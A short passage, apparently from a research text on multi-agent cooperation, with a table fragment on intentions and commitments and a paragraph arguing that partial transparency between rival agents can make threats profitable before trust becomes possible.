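| Intentions | The agents arm mainly because they fear each other | One side learns that the other is hostile or will give in easily |
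| Commitments | Each can make its restraint depend on the other's before either is bound | Either can make an irreversible threat or demand before the other can respond |

Rivals might fare worst when they can only partly read each other. In the earlier simulations of program games, cooperation often appeared only above a threshold of transparency. In the power station example, threats become profitable when B can confirm just over a quarter of them. Agents moving gradually towards full transparency could therefore become able to threaten each other before they can trust each other.
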